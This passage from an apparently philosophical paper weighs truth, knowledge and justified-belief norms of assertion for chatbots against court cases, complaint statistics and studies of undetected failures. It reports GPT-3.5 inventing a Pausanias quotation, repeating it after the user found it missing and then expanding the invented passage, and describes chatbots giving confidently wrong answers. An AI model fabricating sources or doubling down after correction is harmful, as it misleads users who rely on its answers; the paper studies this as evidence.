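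The two court cases fit Kneer and Marsili's proposal that truth makes an assertion successful while good grounds make it permissible. Each plaintiff complained about a false statement, and the result depended partly on whether the company had been careful. But that care concerned the company's whole system, not the chatbot's grounds for one sentence. Negligence and defamation law also exist to deal with harm, and a speaker can break a norm of assertion without harming anyone. The cases therefore show how courts assign liability for AI statements, but they are only indirect evidence of what people expect of a speaker.

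### Why few people complain about a lucky guess

The truth and knowledge norms differ only on true answers that the chatbot did not know, as the bridge examples showed. All these records underrepresent such answers, because a user who receives a true answer usually has no reason to ask how the chatbot arrived at it.

The chatbot in the earlier example answers 1,000 questions about the dates of bridges. It knows 600 of the answers, guesses 40 correctly and gets 360 wrong. Suppose that users report one in five wrong answers but discover only one in a hundred lucky guesses. They would make 72 complaints if they followed the truth norm and an average of 72.4 if they followed the knowledge norm. A study of complaints could not detect that difference.

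Real users miss many false answers too. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it labeled 62,557 of them as having some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. In one common pattern, which they call the confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

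These figures do not directly measure undetected falsehoods. "Failure" includes answering a different question from the one the user meant, and the reported 94% agreement rate compares Claude with another AI model, not with people. Most conversations contain only one user message, so the user had no chance to object in writing. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign drops to 50%.

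Some users who go silent have noticed the error. One person in Erdal's sample asked for ancient Greek texts about crowns for Olympic athletes. GPT-3.5 quoted the travel writer Pausanias as saying that victors at Olympia received crowns of wild olive, and linked to the section where the passage supposedly appeared. The user opened the link, found a description of sculptures, and wrote that the line was not there. GPT-3.5 repeated the quotation. The user then asked for the full text of the section, received a longer version of the invented passage, and stopped replying.

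Of the six conversations, this one comes closest to a complaint about a true but ungrounded answer. Victors at Olympia did receive olive crowns, so the main claim was true, and the user objected to the missing support. But the truth norm also explains the objection, because the statement "the passage is in this section" was false.

Complaints are more likely where errors are easy to see. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test the result and tend to be experts. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure, including one who had noticed none but could not rule out having been affected. Of those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them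 mainly by the poor quality of the content. A lucky guess reads exactly like an answer from a good source, so it has no such flaw for users to notice.

Complaint records could still help test the justified-belief norm. When a chatbot displays its sources, researchers can tell whether it copied an error from a web page or invented it. The truth and knowledge norms forbid both kinds of error, while the justified-belief norm may permit copied ones. If users blamed a chatbot as much for copying an error as for inventing one, that would count against the justified-belief norm.
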